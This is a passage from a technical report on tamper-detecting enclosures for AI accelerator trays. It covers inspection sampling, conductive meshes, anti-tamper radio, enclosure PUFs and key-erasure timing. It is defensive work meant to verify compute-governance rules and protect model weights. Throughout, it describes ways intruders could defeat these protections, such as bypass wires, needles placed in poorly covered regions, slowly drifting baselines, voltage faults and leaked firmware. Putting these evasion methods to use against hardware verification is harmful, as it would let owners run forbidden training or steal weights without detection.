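The bottom row, unlike the simple formula, assumes that inspectors would not check the same GPU twice. With ten altered GPUs and b = 0.1, even checking all 100,000 GPUs would find at least one of them only about 65% of the time.

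The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. About 600 inspections would also be enough for a million GPUs if the owner had altered 1% of them. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who needs thousands of unrestricted accelerators for a forbidden training run, but poorly against someone stealing model weights, who needs to tamper with only one.

Inspection takes considerable effort even in the favourable cases. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals worldwide in 2023, so 6,000 inspections at one data centre would equal almost a quarter of that year's total.

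The formula also assumes that the owner doesn't know which devices the inspector will choose. An owner who gets the list a week ahead can make sure that none of the altered devices are on it, so the inspector should draw the sample on arrival.

A less obvious assumption is that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. Suppose b = 0.5 instead means an even chance that the inspectors can recognise the owner's method at all. If they can't, they will miss it on every device, so no sample size will raise their overall chance of detecting it above 50%. This is a serious concern because the Los Alamos team broke each design with a repeatable technique. Inspectors can reduce the risk by using several kinds of seal and by taking a few randomly chosen trays apart in a laboratory.

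### Worn seals and false accusations

Suppose 1% of untouched seals look suspicious because of heat, handling or poor photographs. An honest company would then have about six false alarms in 600 inspections. If a company had tampered with 1% of its GPUs, the same number of inspections would produce, on average, three real discoveries and six false alarms. If it had tampered with only 0.1%, 6,000 inspections would produce, on average, three real discoveries and about 60 false alarms.

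A single mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a poor basis for an accusation. The inspector can check the repair log and the footage, send the seal to a laboratory, and open the tray with the owner present to compare the circuit board with reference images. The pattern of damage may also help. If the damaged seals are all on the hottest trays, for example, wear is a believable explanation.

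If inspectors get used to excusing damaged seals, an owner can open trays, damage the seals and blame the heat. To guard against this, the parties could first measure the normal rate of damage and agree on a limit. If the true rate is 1%, an honest owner would have 15 or more suspicious seals in a sample of 600 only about once in 700 inspection rounds, so the parties could treat 15 as grounds for a full investigation. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their design goals because false alarms disrupt the owner's work. A more durable seal is therefore worth paying for even if it is no harder to defeat.

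### What an inspection cannot restore

An inspector who confirms a break-in can revoke the device's key and discard every report it has signed since its last clean inspection. With yearly inspections, that could be a year of training records. This may be enough to enforce a rule about past use, because the owner loses the evidence of compliance and has to explain why.

Inspection cannot protect a secret that has already been stolen. Replacing the key protects future messages, but the thief keeps any weights they have copied and any messages they have recorded and decrypted. The usefulness of an inspection therefore depends partly on how quickly harm follows the break-in. To prevent the theft of keys or weights, the enclosure has to detect an intruder before they get through its wall.

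## Meshes, radio and other sensors that detect tampering

Most sensors that detect tampering work the same way. A circuit inside the enclosure drives a signal through something an intruder would have to disturb, such as a wire in the wall or the air in the case. For as long as there is a secret to protect, the circuit repeatedly measures the result, compares it with a baseline recorded when the enclosure was intact, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a set threshold.

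The comparison is the difficult part, because heat, vibration and ageing also move the reading away from the baseline.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a long, thin conductor that zigzags across the wall of the enclosure, with its tracks so close together that a drill should hit one. The simplest version passes a small current through the conductor and measures its resistance. A cut stops the current, and a short circuit between two tracks lowers the resistance.

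The smallest hole that a mesh can detect depends on its spacing. Take parallel tracks of width w with gaps of width g. A drill thinner than g can pass between two tracks without touching either. To be certain of severing a track wherever the drill enters, the hole needs a diameter of at least

d = 2w + g.

In the worst case, a hole starts just inside the edge of one track and must extend across the rest of that track, the gap and the whole of the next track to break the circuit. If tracks and gaps are both 0.2 millimetres wide, a needle slightly thinner than 0.2 millimetres can pass between tracks, and only holes of 0.6 millimetres or more are sure to break the circuit. A second layer whose tracks cover the first layer's gaps blocks the straight path between tracks and reduces the minimum hole size sure to break a circuit to 0.4 millimetres.

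A smaller hole may only nick a track. If it removes half the width of a copper track over 0.2 millimetres, in a loop 10 metres long, the loop's resistance rises by about 0.002%. Warming the loop by 0.005 degrees Celsius would have the same effect, because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree. A designer can reduce this problem by comparing neighbouring tracks, which warm up together.

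An intruder who finds a track can also bypass it by scraping it bare at two points, joining them with a wire and drilling between them. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, recommends a high-resistance conductor, so that even a small change is measurable. He also suggests folding the conductor back on itself so that neighbouring strands are far apart electrically and accidentally joining them causes a large change. Copper tracks on a rigid circuit board are cheaper but give only moderate security, because their regular spacing makes them easy to find and a wire attaches to them easily.

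Patient attackers have beaten simple wire meshes. IBM's mid-1980s design had fine wire wound loosely in epoxy resin. According to *Tamper Resistance*, slow sandblasting could expose the wires and let an attacker connect bypasses. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to uncover a battery-powered chip behind a similar barrier while the chip was still running.

Another method measures capacitance, the ability of two nearby conductors to store charge between them. Capacitance is roughly proportional to the area where the conductors overlap, so a hole that removes 5% of the overlap at one crossing lowers the capacitance there by about 5%, even if both tracks still conduct. The spacing of the crossings and the precision of the circuit that measures these very small charges limit what the mesh can detect.

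Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, monitor a mesh with time domain reflectometry, a technique from cable testing. The circuit sends a short pulse down the track and times the echoes. Damage alters the echo from that spot, so a bypass with exactly the right resistance could still change the reading. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) gives the aim as better sensitivity and accuracy. Outsiders can't easily compare these methods with commercial practice, because there is little public information about how manufacturers build their meshes. For that reason, jaseg surveyed about 30 devices in *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*.

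Most meshes protect small objects, but a rack server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 centimetres has a surface area of about 0.9 square metres. Covering it with one layer of mesh, with tracks and gaps 0.2 millimetres wide, would take about 2.25 kilometres of track, or 225 loops of 10 metres. The mesh would also need holes for air, cables and coolant.

### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, a cryptographic card that went on sale in August 1997, shows how the parts of a sensing enclosure fit together. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes its construction. IBM wrapped a circuit board holding a processor, encryption chips and memory in flexible sheets of mesh. A thin, flat cable ran out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left an opening. IBM then encased the package in potting, a protective resin, and placed it inside a grounded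 metal shield that reduces interference and stray emissions.

The cutaway drawing by Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor*, shows the layers in the same order. *Tamper Resistance* instead places the shield inside the mesh, where an intruder couldn't cut a slot in it to act as an antenna. The designers' own account is probably more reliable on this point.

The mesh has four overlapping zigzag patterns doped into a urethane sheet. The nonmetallic conductors closely resemble the surrounding potting in appearance and chemistry, so an intruder has trouble finding them, and a solvent that removes the potting is likely to damage them too. The sensing circuit detects breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and accidental contact between layers.

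The IBM 4758 card keeps its keys in two static RAM memories, one for software secrets and one for firmware secrets. A small battery can sustain this type of memory for a long time. An alarm erases both memories without using software, which would be too slow and unreliable according to Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*.

Ross Anderson and his students at Cambridge put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They did extract keys and PINs, but they did it by sending unexpected sequences of valid commands to the banking software that most customers ran on it. Their failure to get through the hardware is good evidence that the mesh works, although a state could spend far more than a university group.

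A GPU gives off too much heat to simply go into the same wrapping. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* lists the card's typical power consumption as 7.2 watts, and a B200 can give off more than 160 times as much heat. Even at 7.2 watts, Dyer and colleagues found that the sealed package made heat hard to remove and limited how fast the components could run.

### Anti-tamper radio

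Radio can monitor the space inside a case without a mesh on every wall. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits at many frequencies in turn, and the other receives the signal after it has bounced off the walls and components. The received strength varies with frequency, and this pattern serves as a fingerprint of the interior. A needle pushed through the lid changes some of the signal's paths, which alters the fingerprint.

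To compare two fingerprints, let a be the strength at one frequency now and b the strength in the reference measurement. The difference at that frequency is

1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The formula gives 0 if the strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A 10% change in strength gives about 0.0045. The system averages the result over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is above the threshold. Because the formula compares relative strengths, weak frequencies count as much as strong ones.

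Staat and colleagues tested the method with a robot that lowered metal needles through holes in a lid. The bench version was an empty aluminium box, 60 × 31 × 11 centimetres, with two antennas that covered 2 to 9 gigahertz. The system reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick once they were at least 16 millimetres inside. A 0.3-millimetre needle had no noticeable effect in about the first 10 millimetres, because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall.

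The second test used a working Dell server in a standard 19-inch case, 9 centimetres high. For ten days, the researchers alternated the processors between idle and full load about every three hours while the robot inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. They first recorded 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes using an expensive laboratory instrument. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

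These results are encouraging, but an attacker would do better than the robot. The researchers left out 53 of the lid's 170 usable holes, nearly all because the antennas covered that part of the case poorly, and an attacker would choose that part. The underside of the motherboard, close to the bottom wall, is probably also weak, though more antennas or a different layout might help. The researchers also suggest trying a plastic needle that carries a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less than solid metal. However, they drilled the holes in advance, and a real attacker might set off the alarm by drilling.

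The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, ten days without an alarm would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than about once every three days on average.

A full reading took about 2.5 seconds because the system averaged ten sweeps of about a quarter of a second each. Staat and colleagues did not optimise for speed and expect faster versions to be possible. The method suits servers that need repairs better than a wrapped mesh does, because a technician can open the case, close it and record a new reference.

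### Adding a reconfigurable surface

The original system also transmitted across 7 gigahertz of spectrum, which might break radio regulations. An attacker with an exact copy of the server could try to evade the system by measuring how a needle changes the signal, then broadcasting a second signal that cancels the change.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors. Each can reflect radio waves normally or inverted, so the board has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, each of which changes the waves' paths inside the case. If the system keeps the current pattern secret, an attacker doesn't know which signal to broadcast.

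The researchers tested this in a desktop computer with 250 holes in the lid, using a 0.3-millimetre needle at a depth of 20 millimetres. They simulated the deception from measured data and assumed an attacker who broadcasts the average correction over many patterns. At the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles. This protection works only if the patterns stay secret, so the circuit that chooses them also has to be inside the boundary. In the experiment, that circuit and the measuring instrument were outside the case.

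Cutting the bandwidth made detection much worse. With the full 7 gigahertz and a fixed pattern, the system missed no needles. With 20 megahertz, the width of an ordinary Wi-Fi channel, it missed 77% at one of the better frequencies. Different random patterns lowered the miss rate to between 36% and 70%. The researchers could also find a good pattern without testing any needles, by choosing one that made the received signal as weak as possible. Many reflections then almost cancel, so a small disturbance has a large effect.

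### A mesh that spins

In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) protect the mesh by moving it. Their inertial HSM spins a fairly crude circuit-board mesh around the protected computer, at more than 500 revolutions per minute according to Staat and colleagues. At 500 revolutions per minute, a point 10 centimetres from the axis moves at about 5 metres per second. To scrape a track bare or solder on a bypass, an intruder must stop the mesh or spin along with it.

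An accelerometer on the rotor detects any attempt to stop the rotation. Götte and Scheuermann (2021), in *Tech Report*, propose using ordinary commercial sensors. In the same example, the accelerometer would measure about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Acceleration varies with the square of speed, so slowing the rotor by 10% would reduce the reading by 19%, which is easy to detect.

A moving mesh doesn't have to cover the whole surface at once, so it could suit larger and hotter computers than a potted module can hold. If the rotor had four panels with open gaps between them, a panel would pass any point about every 30 milliseconds and would hit any tool left in a gap longer than that. Air could flow through the gaps.

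The rotor needs a motor and its own connections for power and data. Götte and Scheuermann consider wear and power consumption unproblematic, citing PC fans and hard disks. But fans and disks fail, and an operator with 10,000 spinning enclosures would have to treat every worn bearing as a possible break-in. A mesh turning around the long axis of the Dell server would also need a space 46 centimetres across, as tall as five such servers. Cables and coolant would have to enter along the axis, where the mesh hardly moves.

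### Temperature, voltage, radiation and light

Other sensors have to cover attacks that don't pierce the wall, or that disable the response before the intruder breaks in. For example, a thief could freeze the enclosure, cut it open and move the memory to another machine before the keys fade. Static RAM can keep its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

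| Sensor | Attack it answers | Possible false alarm or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Freezing the key memory so that it survives a loss of power | An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C |
| High temperature | Overheating the processor until it makes errors | A failed fan or pump |
| Voltage | Making a chip skip a check or fail to erase its memory | Disturbances in the power supply |
| Radiation | Using X-rays to fix data in memory so that erasure fails | A cheap sensor can miss a low dose over a long time |
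| Light | Opening or cutting into a dark case | Light through a vent |

The 4758 treats only some unusual readings as attacks. If the supply voltage falls below the working range, the card holds its processor in reset until the voltage recovers, because the voltage also falls at every normal shutdown. If the voltage rises above the safe limit, the card erases its keys. High temperatures also cause a reset at first, and the card erases its keys only if the temperature exceeds the limit for safe storage.

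Designers have to consider combinations of conditions as well as separate limits for each. Weingart warns that a chip running too hot on too little voltage may behave in ways its manufacturer never specified. The sensors also have to be fast, or they can miss a sudden voltage drop, as in the attack on AMD's FPGAs.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes intrusions harder to detect. Suppose a sensor takes one independent reading per second, or about 31.5 million a year, and the readings from an intact enclosure vary around the baseline in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To limit one tray to an average of one false alarm a year, the threshold has to be about 5.4σ above the baseline. To limit 10,000 trays to one false alarm a year between them, it has to be about 6.9σ above. At that threshold, an intrusion would have to raise the reading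 by about 9.2σ for a single measurement to have a 99% chance of detecting it.

In this model, protecting 10,000 trays instead of one means giving up fairly little sensitivity. But the largest disturbances in a computer don't follow a bell curve. When a fan starts, the reading can jump and stay different until the fan stops. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured this effect with a single fan and a 20-megahertz signal.

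| Reflector pattern | Fan | Threshold | Needles missed | False alarms, share of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 24% | 0% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 7% | 83% |
| Random | On | Set with fan on | 77% | 0% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | Off | Set with fan off | 25% | 0% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan off | 20% | 2.4% |
| Chosen to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan on | 23% | 0% |

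With random patterns, the fan made the system either raise an alarm at most readings or miss most needles. Choosing a pattern that made the signal insensitive to the fan removed most of these errors, but a 2.4% false alarm rate is still far too high for an alarm that erases keys. At one reading per second, it would mean a false alarm about every 42 seconds.

An accelerator tray would be even harder to monitor by radio. Staat and colleagues saw the reading shift when their server started up and when its load changed, and the load on a GPU can swing much faster. In a liquid-cooled tray, the coolant might also interfere, because water absorbs radio waves and a bubble or a shifting hose could change their paths. Neither radio team tested GPU load or liquid cooling. Heat causes a similar problem for meshes. Warming a copper mesh by 20°C raises its resistance by about 8%, 4,000 times the effect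 of the nick described earlier.

Designers could store a separate baseline for each operating state, or let the baseline follow slow changes such as ageing. An attacker who owns the machine could exploit either remedy. He controls the workload and often the fans, so he can choose the operating state in which the sensor is least sensitive while his technicians drill. If the baseline adapts over weeks, he can push a needle in by a fraction of a millimetre a day. Staat and colleagues say adapting baselines need more research for this reason.

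Combining two sensors can reduce false alarms or missed intrusions, but it increases the other. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of tests and misses 10% of intrusions, independently of the other. If the enclosure responds only when both sensors trigger, false alarms fall to 0.01% but missed intrusions rise to 19%. If it responds when either triggers, missed intrusions fall to 1% but false alarms roughly double. To reduce both, a designer needs a better sensor or an environment with fewer disturbances. The right compromise depends on how much damage the response does.

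### When the power goes off

An intruder's easiest way to stop a sensor is to unplug it. Staat and colleagues therefore treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because the sensor can't detect tampering while it is off. The sensing circuit needs a battery to keep working when it is unplugged, during a power cut or in transit. In the IBM 4758, the same battery powers the circuit and the key memory, so a dead battery also erases the keys.

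Battery life is the capacity divided by the current. A 3.6-volt lithium cell that holds 2.4 ampere-hours could run a high-resistance mesh with a simple circuit that draws 25 microamperes for 96,000 hours, or about 11 years, if the cell itself lasts that long. A radio that draws 100 milliamperes would empty the same cell in 24 hours. Switching the radio on only 1% of the time would extend this to 100 days, but an intruder would then have long gaps between measurements in which to work. A 2-watt motor, enough for a small PC fan, would drain the cell in about four hours.

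Batteries also need replacing. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM Battery* describes a 3.6-volt, non-rechargeable lithium battery in one of the company's HSMs, which gives a warning when the voltage drops below 2.75 volts. On the 4758, technicians have to connect a fresh battery before they remove an old one. IBM warns that otherwise the card can lose its protected memory and become useless. An operator with 10,000 enclosures and a five-year replacement cycle would have to replace batteries in five or six enclosures a day, so the batteries should be outside the security boundary, where technicians can reach them without opening it.

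Transport can also trigger the sensors, because they stay on. IBM requires the 4764, a successor to the 4758, to be shipped in an insulated box with gel packs and kept at −15 °C or above, because its tamper sensors can permanently disable it outside the specified conditions. IBM's manual for the newer 4769 also warns that the card can't be recovered if a sensor is triggered by accident. Anderson bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

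A data centre could provide larger backup batteries for trays in its racks, but trays in storage or in transit would still depend on their own batteries. The alternative is an enclosure that needs no power while the machine is off, because the machine regenerates the key from the enclosure's physical structure at start-up.

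## Enclosures whose structure generates the key

Two circuit boards from the same production line differ slightly in the width, thickness and roughness of their copper tracks, and nobody can choose or copy those differences. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns such differences into a number. In an enclosure PUF, the tracks run through the enclosure's walls, so cutting a wall changes the number. The device derives its key from that number, so it has no stored key to guard while it is off.

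The best-documented design comes from the Fraunhofer institute AISEC near Munich, with partners in Munich and Singapore. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes covers made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. Each cover has two layers of 16 electrodes, with tracks and gaps 0.1 millimetres wide. Each electrode in one layer crosses each electrode in the other about 1,800 times, giving the pair a total capacitance of roughly 50 picofarads. Manufacturing variation accounts for less than 0.3% of that.

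To isolate the variation, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite sine waves and measures the current in an electrode that crosses both. The size of the current is

I = ωV × |C₁ − C₂|,

where ω is the angular frequency of the wave, V its voltage, and C₁ and C₂ the two capacitances. The large common part cancels and the small random difference remains. Eight pairs of driven electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes give 128 readings, on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000 points.

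### From enrolment to monitoring

Enrolment takes place once, at a trusted factory. A circuit inside the finished enclosure measures the cover, derives a key, encrypts the device's secrets with it and stores the encrypted secrets in ordinary memory. It also stores helper data to compensate for noise in later measurements, then discards the key. An attacker may read the encrypted secrets and the helper data, so neither should reveal the key.

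At each power-up, the circuit checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits. It then measures all 128 differences ten times and averages them, which takes 384 milliseconds. It combines the averages with the helper data to recompute the key. If the cover is intact, the key decrypts the secrets.

From then on, the secrets are in working memory in readable form, so the circuit uses the same electrodes to detect tampering. It raises an alarm if an electrode breaks, if a reading moves too far from its start-up value, or if a reading changes too much between two measurements. It also measures the full capacitance of each electrode pair and raises an alarm if a value is more than 15% away from the average. The circuit sends two "heartbeat" signals to the computer it protects, which erases its own secrets if the signals indicate an attack. An intruder therefore can't prevent the erasure just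 by destroying the sensing circuit.

### Turning noisy readings into a stable key

Repeated measurements of a cover never agree exactly. In the 2019 design, averaged readings vary with a standard deviation of about 39 points. Changes in temperature also shift the readings. Subtracting the average of each electrode pair's readings removes the shift they share, and Immler and colleagues put the remaining drift between −20 and +60 °C at under 130 points.

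The circuit tolerates these changes by dividing the scale into intervals about 500 points wide and keeping only the number of the interval each reading falls in. A reading in the middle of its interval can then move by 250 points either way, which roughly covers the drift plus 3.29 standard deviations of noise (130 + 3.29 × 39 ≈ 258). Few readings start in the middle, so the helper data include an offset that moves each reading there.

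Suppose a reading is 1,460 at enrolment. It falls in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500, whose midpoint is 1,250, so the stored offset is −210.

| Situation | Reading | With offset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 1,460 | 1,250 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Later start, noise only | 1,515 | 1,305 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Hot start, drift and noise | 1,630 | 1,420 | 1,000–1,500 |
| After drilling, shift of 600 | 2,060 | 1,850 | 1,500–2,000 |

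Without the offset, both later starts would give the wrong interval. The offset is fairly safe to publish because it gives only the position within an interval, not which of the 40 intervals it is.

At room temperature, each reading still lands in the wrong interval up to 0.1% of the time. At that maximum rate, with 128 readings, about one startup in eight would produce the wrong key (1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 12%), so the helper data must also support an error-correcting code.

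A simple code shows the principle. Suppose the intervals are numbered 0 to 39 and five readings give 22, 5, 31, 17 and 12. At enrolment, the circuit picks a secret digit, say 7, adds it to each number and publishes the sums: 29, 12, 38, 24 and 19. (Sums wrap around at 40.) At a later start, only the third reading has changed, to 33. The circuit subtracts the new readings from the published sums, gets 7, 7, 5, 7 and 7, and takes the majority value, 7. It hashes many such digits into a key.

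Error correction reduces the secrecy of the key. The published sums reveal how the five readings differ from one another, so the five readings together protect only one digit. The sums also leak a little about that digit, because readings fall into the middle intervals more often than into the outer ones. Better codes lose less secrecy, but every code can also correct errors caused by tampering. If a drill changes only one of the five readings, the majority vote corrects it and the enclosure still releases its key to the intruder. The designer needs a code that corrects all the errors that heat, noise and ageing produce, but fails on the number produced by the smallest hole an attacker could use.

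### The envelope of 2018 and the covers of 2019

In 2018, Immler, Obermaier and their co-authors built B-TREPID, a battery-free envelope. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an 18.5 × 9 centimetre sheet that wraps around a case. Like the later covers, it gives 128 readings. Their estimated maximum entropy, a measure of their unpredictability, is 560 bits, and a 0.3-millimetre drill hole destroys about 80 of those bits.

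The 2019 covers are 14 × 14 centimetres and fit over the top and bottom of a circuit board. The researchers measured 115 top covers. With intervals wide enough for the temperature range they assumed, each reading yields about 4.2 bits of entropy on average, or about 535 bits per cover. Min-entropy, a stricter measure that assumes the attacker guesses the most likely value first, is 3.46 bits per reading, or about 443 bits per cover.

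They then drilled into several covers. To see how the holes affected the key, they turned off the check for broken electrodes. That check would have detected every unrepaired hole that cut an electrode.

| Attack | Readings in the wrong interval, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 |
| 0.3 mm hole at the centre of an electrode | 47 |
| 5 mm hole, cut electrodes reconnected | 18 |
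| 0.3 mm hole, cut electrodes reconnected | 8 |

A hole that cuts one electrode in each layer should change at least 23 readings, because 16 involve the damaged pair, eight involve the damaged receiver, and one reading is in both groups. Holes of 0.33 millimetres, placed to cut two neighbouring electrodes symmetrically, also did obvious damage.

The repaired holes are more worrying because temperature typically puts up to three to five readings in the wrong interval, which is close to eight. An attacker who learned the other 120 values would have to guess only about 28 bits, or some 200 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could easily try. Immler and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of standard manufacturing. They chose the position of that hole using their knowledge of the cover's values, which a real attacker would not have. For the 5-millimetre hole, they reconnected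 one layer from the inside before mounting the cover. The check on full capacitances would still have detected both repairs.

X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but gave no useful information about the capacitances. The team lacked the laser it needed for another attack, in which the intruder patches a hole with a piece cut from a second cover.

There is less evidence on reliability. The temperature test used three covers and one measuring board. After several rounds of accelerated ageing, at up to 110 °C and at 85% humidity, most readings returned to within 30 points of their original values, though some in the folded flaps did not. The ageing tests did not include the measuring circuit. The paper also leaves the error-correcting code for later work, so it gives no failure rate for the complete key.

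### Heat can look like a drill

Garb and colleagues reanalysed the temperature data for the covers and found much larger drifts than the 2019 figure of 130 points, which came from 16 readings on one electrode pair, chosen as representative. Between 20 °C and 60 °C, readings moved by as much as 1,500 points, though most changes were within 700. A reading counts as damaged if it shifts by at least 500 points, so heat over this range can change an individual reading as much as a drill does.

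Wider intervals would restore reliability but weaken security. To tolerate drifts of 700 points, each interval would have to be about 1,660 points wide. Entropy would fall from about 4.2 to 2.5 bits per reading, and many of the shifts from drilling would go undetected. It is probably better to compensate for temperature more precisely, or to let a hot machine cool to a set temperature before it derives the key.

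Garb and colleagues also replaced the ordinary error-correcting code with a wiretap code, which adds randomness so that readings with only the usual noise still yield the key, while readings with the extra errors from a drilled hole reveal almost nothing about it. In simulation, a 306-bit secret gave 100 bits of security, so an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

A cover with 128 readings may be too small. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculate that a practical design with eight intervals per reading needs at least 459 readings for 128-bit security. They also show that 1,400 would be enough in two scenarios where an intruder destroys 18% or 36% of the readings. An unrepaired hole in the 2019 cover destroys at least 18%. Maringer and Hiller prove that earlier helper-data schemes can't reach the required security without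 leaking information about the secret. Their model includes measurement noise but not temperature, so a real enclosure may need more readings.

The approach may still work, but these results mean that the published covers are prototypes and that 535 bits of raw entropy shouldn't be treated as a 535-bit key.

### PUFs that are already inside chips

Many chips can already derive a key from their own memory. When static RAM powers up, small manufacturing differences make each cell settle at 0 or 1, in a pattern that is nearly the same every time. An SRAM PUF derives the key from that pattern, using helper data to correct the bits that vary. The key is absent while the chip is off, which makes it harder to steal than a key in permanent fuses.

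An SRAM PUF protects nothing outside the chip, however. If an attacker solders an interposer to the memory bus or disturbs the power supply, the SRAM cells still power up in the same pattern and the chip derives the correct key. An enclosure PUF also covers the power regulators, external memory and wiring. Immler and colleagues combine the cover's key with a secret in the chip, so an attacker who obtains only one can't reconstruct the device's identity.

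### Scaling up to an accelerator tray

Covering the 0.9-square-metre surface of the rack server measured earlier would take about 46 covers of the 2019 size. One circuit measuring them in turn would need about 18 seconds at each start, which is tolerable for a machine that seldom restarts. A separate circuit for each cover could reduce this to less than half a second. *Capacitive Multi-Channel Security Sensor IC for Tamper-Resistant Enclosures* presents a chip that measures more than 128 capacitances. Garb and colleagues describe a chip about 5 millimetres square that is faster than the original circuit but less accurate.

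Each cover should produce its own key, and the tray's key should require all 46. If the covers were combined into one long key, and heat put four readings per cover in the wrong interval, the code would have to correct 184 errors across the tray. It could then also correct the 23 errors that a single hole causes, and the hole would go undetected. With separate keys, one cover that fails to produce its key stops the tray, so each has to be very reliable. Maringer and Hiller mention targets of one failure in a million or a billion key derivations. If 10,000 trays each restarted once a week, they would derive about 24 million cover keys a year. About 24 of those would fail each year at the first target, and one in about 40 years at the second.

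A radio version could avoid covering the walls with electrodes. *Enclosure-PUF*, by Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, demonstrates one for off-the-shelf computers and calls it easy to retrofit. The reading could at least be taken at power-up, before the fans and GPUs start to disturb it.

The lack of a battery helps most in shipping and storage, where low temperatures or a dead battery could otherwise make a tray erase its keys. But an attacker can drill, repair and X-ray a stored tray for months without setting off an alarm, and the attack fails only if the damage is still detectable when the tray is switched on.

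The PUF's advantage largely disappears while an accelerator is running, and accelerators in a data centre run most of the time. The 2019 design keeps its key inside the measuring circuit and lets the host request only particular operations. However, decrypted model weights still sit in the GPU's memory, where only the active monitoring protects them. As usual with such monitoring, false alarms are a problem, and they are more likely if the tray takes its reference readings while cold and then heats up under load. The monitoring also needs enough backup power to finish erasing the secrets if an intruder cuts the power.

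### What the accelerator needs the key for

Breaking the enclosure destroys the key but leaves the GPU intact. An inspector would notice, because the tray could no longer sign the random number she sends. But the owner can move the GPU to another board and run it without the key, unless the GPU needs something that only the key can unlock.

The 2019 design already proposes decrypting the host's firmware with the cover's key. Doing the same with a GPU's firmware would keep the GPU from starting without the key, but only until a readable copy of the firmware leaks. Every accelerator of the same model runs the same firmware, so an owner who obtains one copy, from a single successful break-in or from an employee of the manufacturer, can load it onto all the accelerators he has opened. The manufacturer's signature doesn't prevent this, because the leaked copy is validly signed.

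Each device should have a different unlocking secret. For example, the GPU die could send the enclosure a random number at every start and begin computing only after the enclosure signs it. A fixed unlocking code would be weaker, because an attacker who recorded it could replay it after removing the enclosure. With signatures, the die has to store only a public key, so the manufacturer has no list of secrets that could leak. Repairs complicate this, because a new cover produces a new key and somebody has to authorise the die to accept it, and an attacker who stole the ability to do this could unlock every device.

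Licences could serve the same purpose. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that perform operations only if they hold a valid licence. A regulator could encrypt each licence so that only one enclosure's key can decrypt it. An owner who broke the enclosure could keep using the accelerator only until the current licence expired, which would be at most a month if licences lasted a month.

Both schemes depend on a check inside the die, and an attacker who can make the chip skip that check, perhaps with a voltage fault, doesn't need the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update might make existing accelerators require periodic authorisation, but warn that signed firmware does not fully resist physical attack. Building the check into the hardware would be stronger. They roughly estimate that changing the hardware in all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and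 accelerators already in use would still lack the changes.

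## Erasing keys, revoking trust and disabling the chip in response

An alarm inside an enclosure helps only if the response finishes before the intruder gets what he wants. Suppose a clock starts when he breaks through the boundary. The response succeeds if

t_detect + t_act < t_reach,

where t_detect is the time until a sensor raises the alarm, t_act is the time the response then takes, and t_reach is the time the intruder needs to get from the wall to the asset.

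This condition limits where a designer can put the keys. Anti-tamper radio took about 2.5 seconds per reading and reliably detected a 0.1-millimetre needle only once it was 16 millimetres inside. A tool advancing at 5 millimetres per second covers another 12.5 millimetres during one reading, so the keys have to be at least 28.5 millimetres from the wall. At 50 millimetres per second, the minimum is 141 millimetres, more than the height of the server in the experiment. If a mesh circuit reacts within a millisecond, the faster tool advances only 0.05 millimetres. Enclosure PUFs have a similar problem to the radio, because rederiving the key can take seconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest pairing them with active sensing that responds in about a millisecond.

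The value of t_reach also depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder stealing a key has to read it, but one who wants to keep the accelerator from being disabled only has to disconnect the circuit that would disable it, which may be closer to the enclosure wall than the GPU is.

### Why a small key is easier to erase

HSMs usually respond to tampering by erasing their keys. Staat and colleagues note that FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, calls for this at security level 3 and above.

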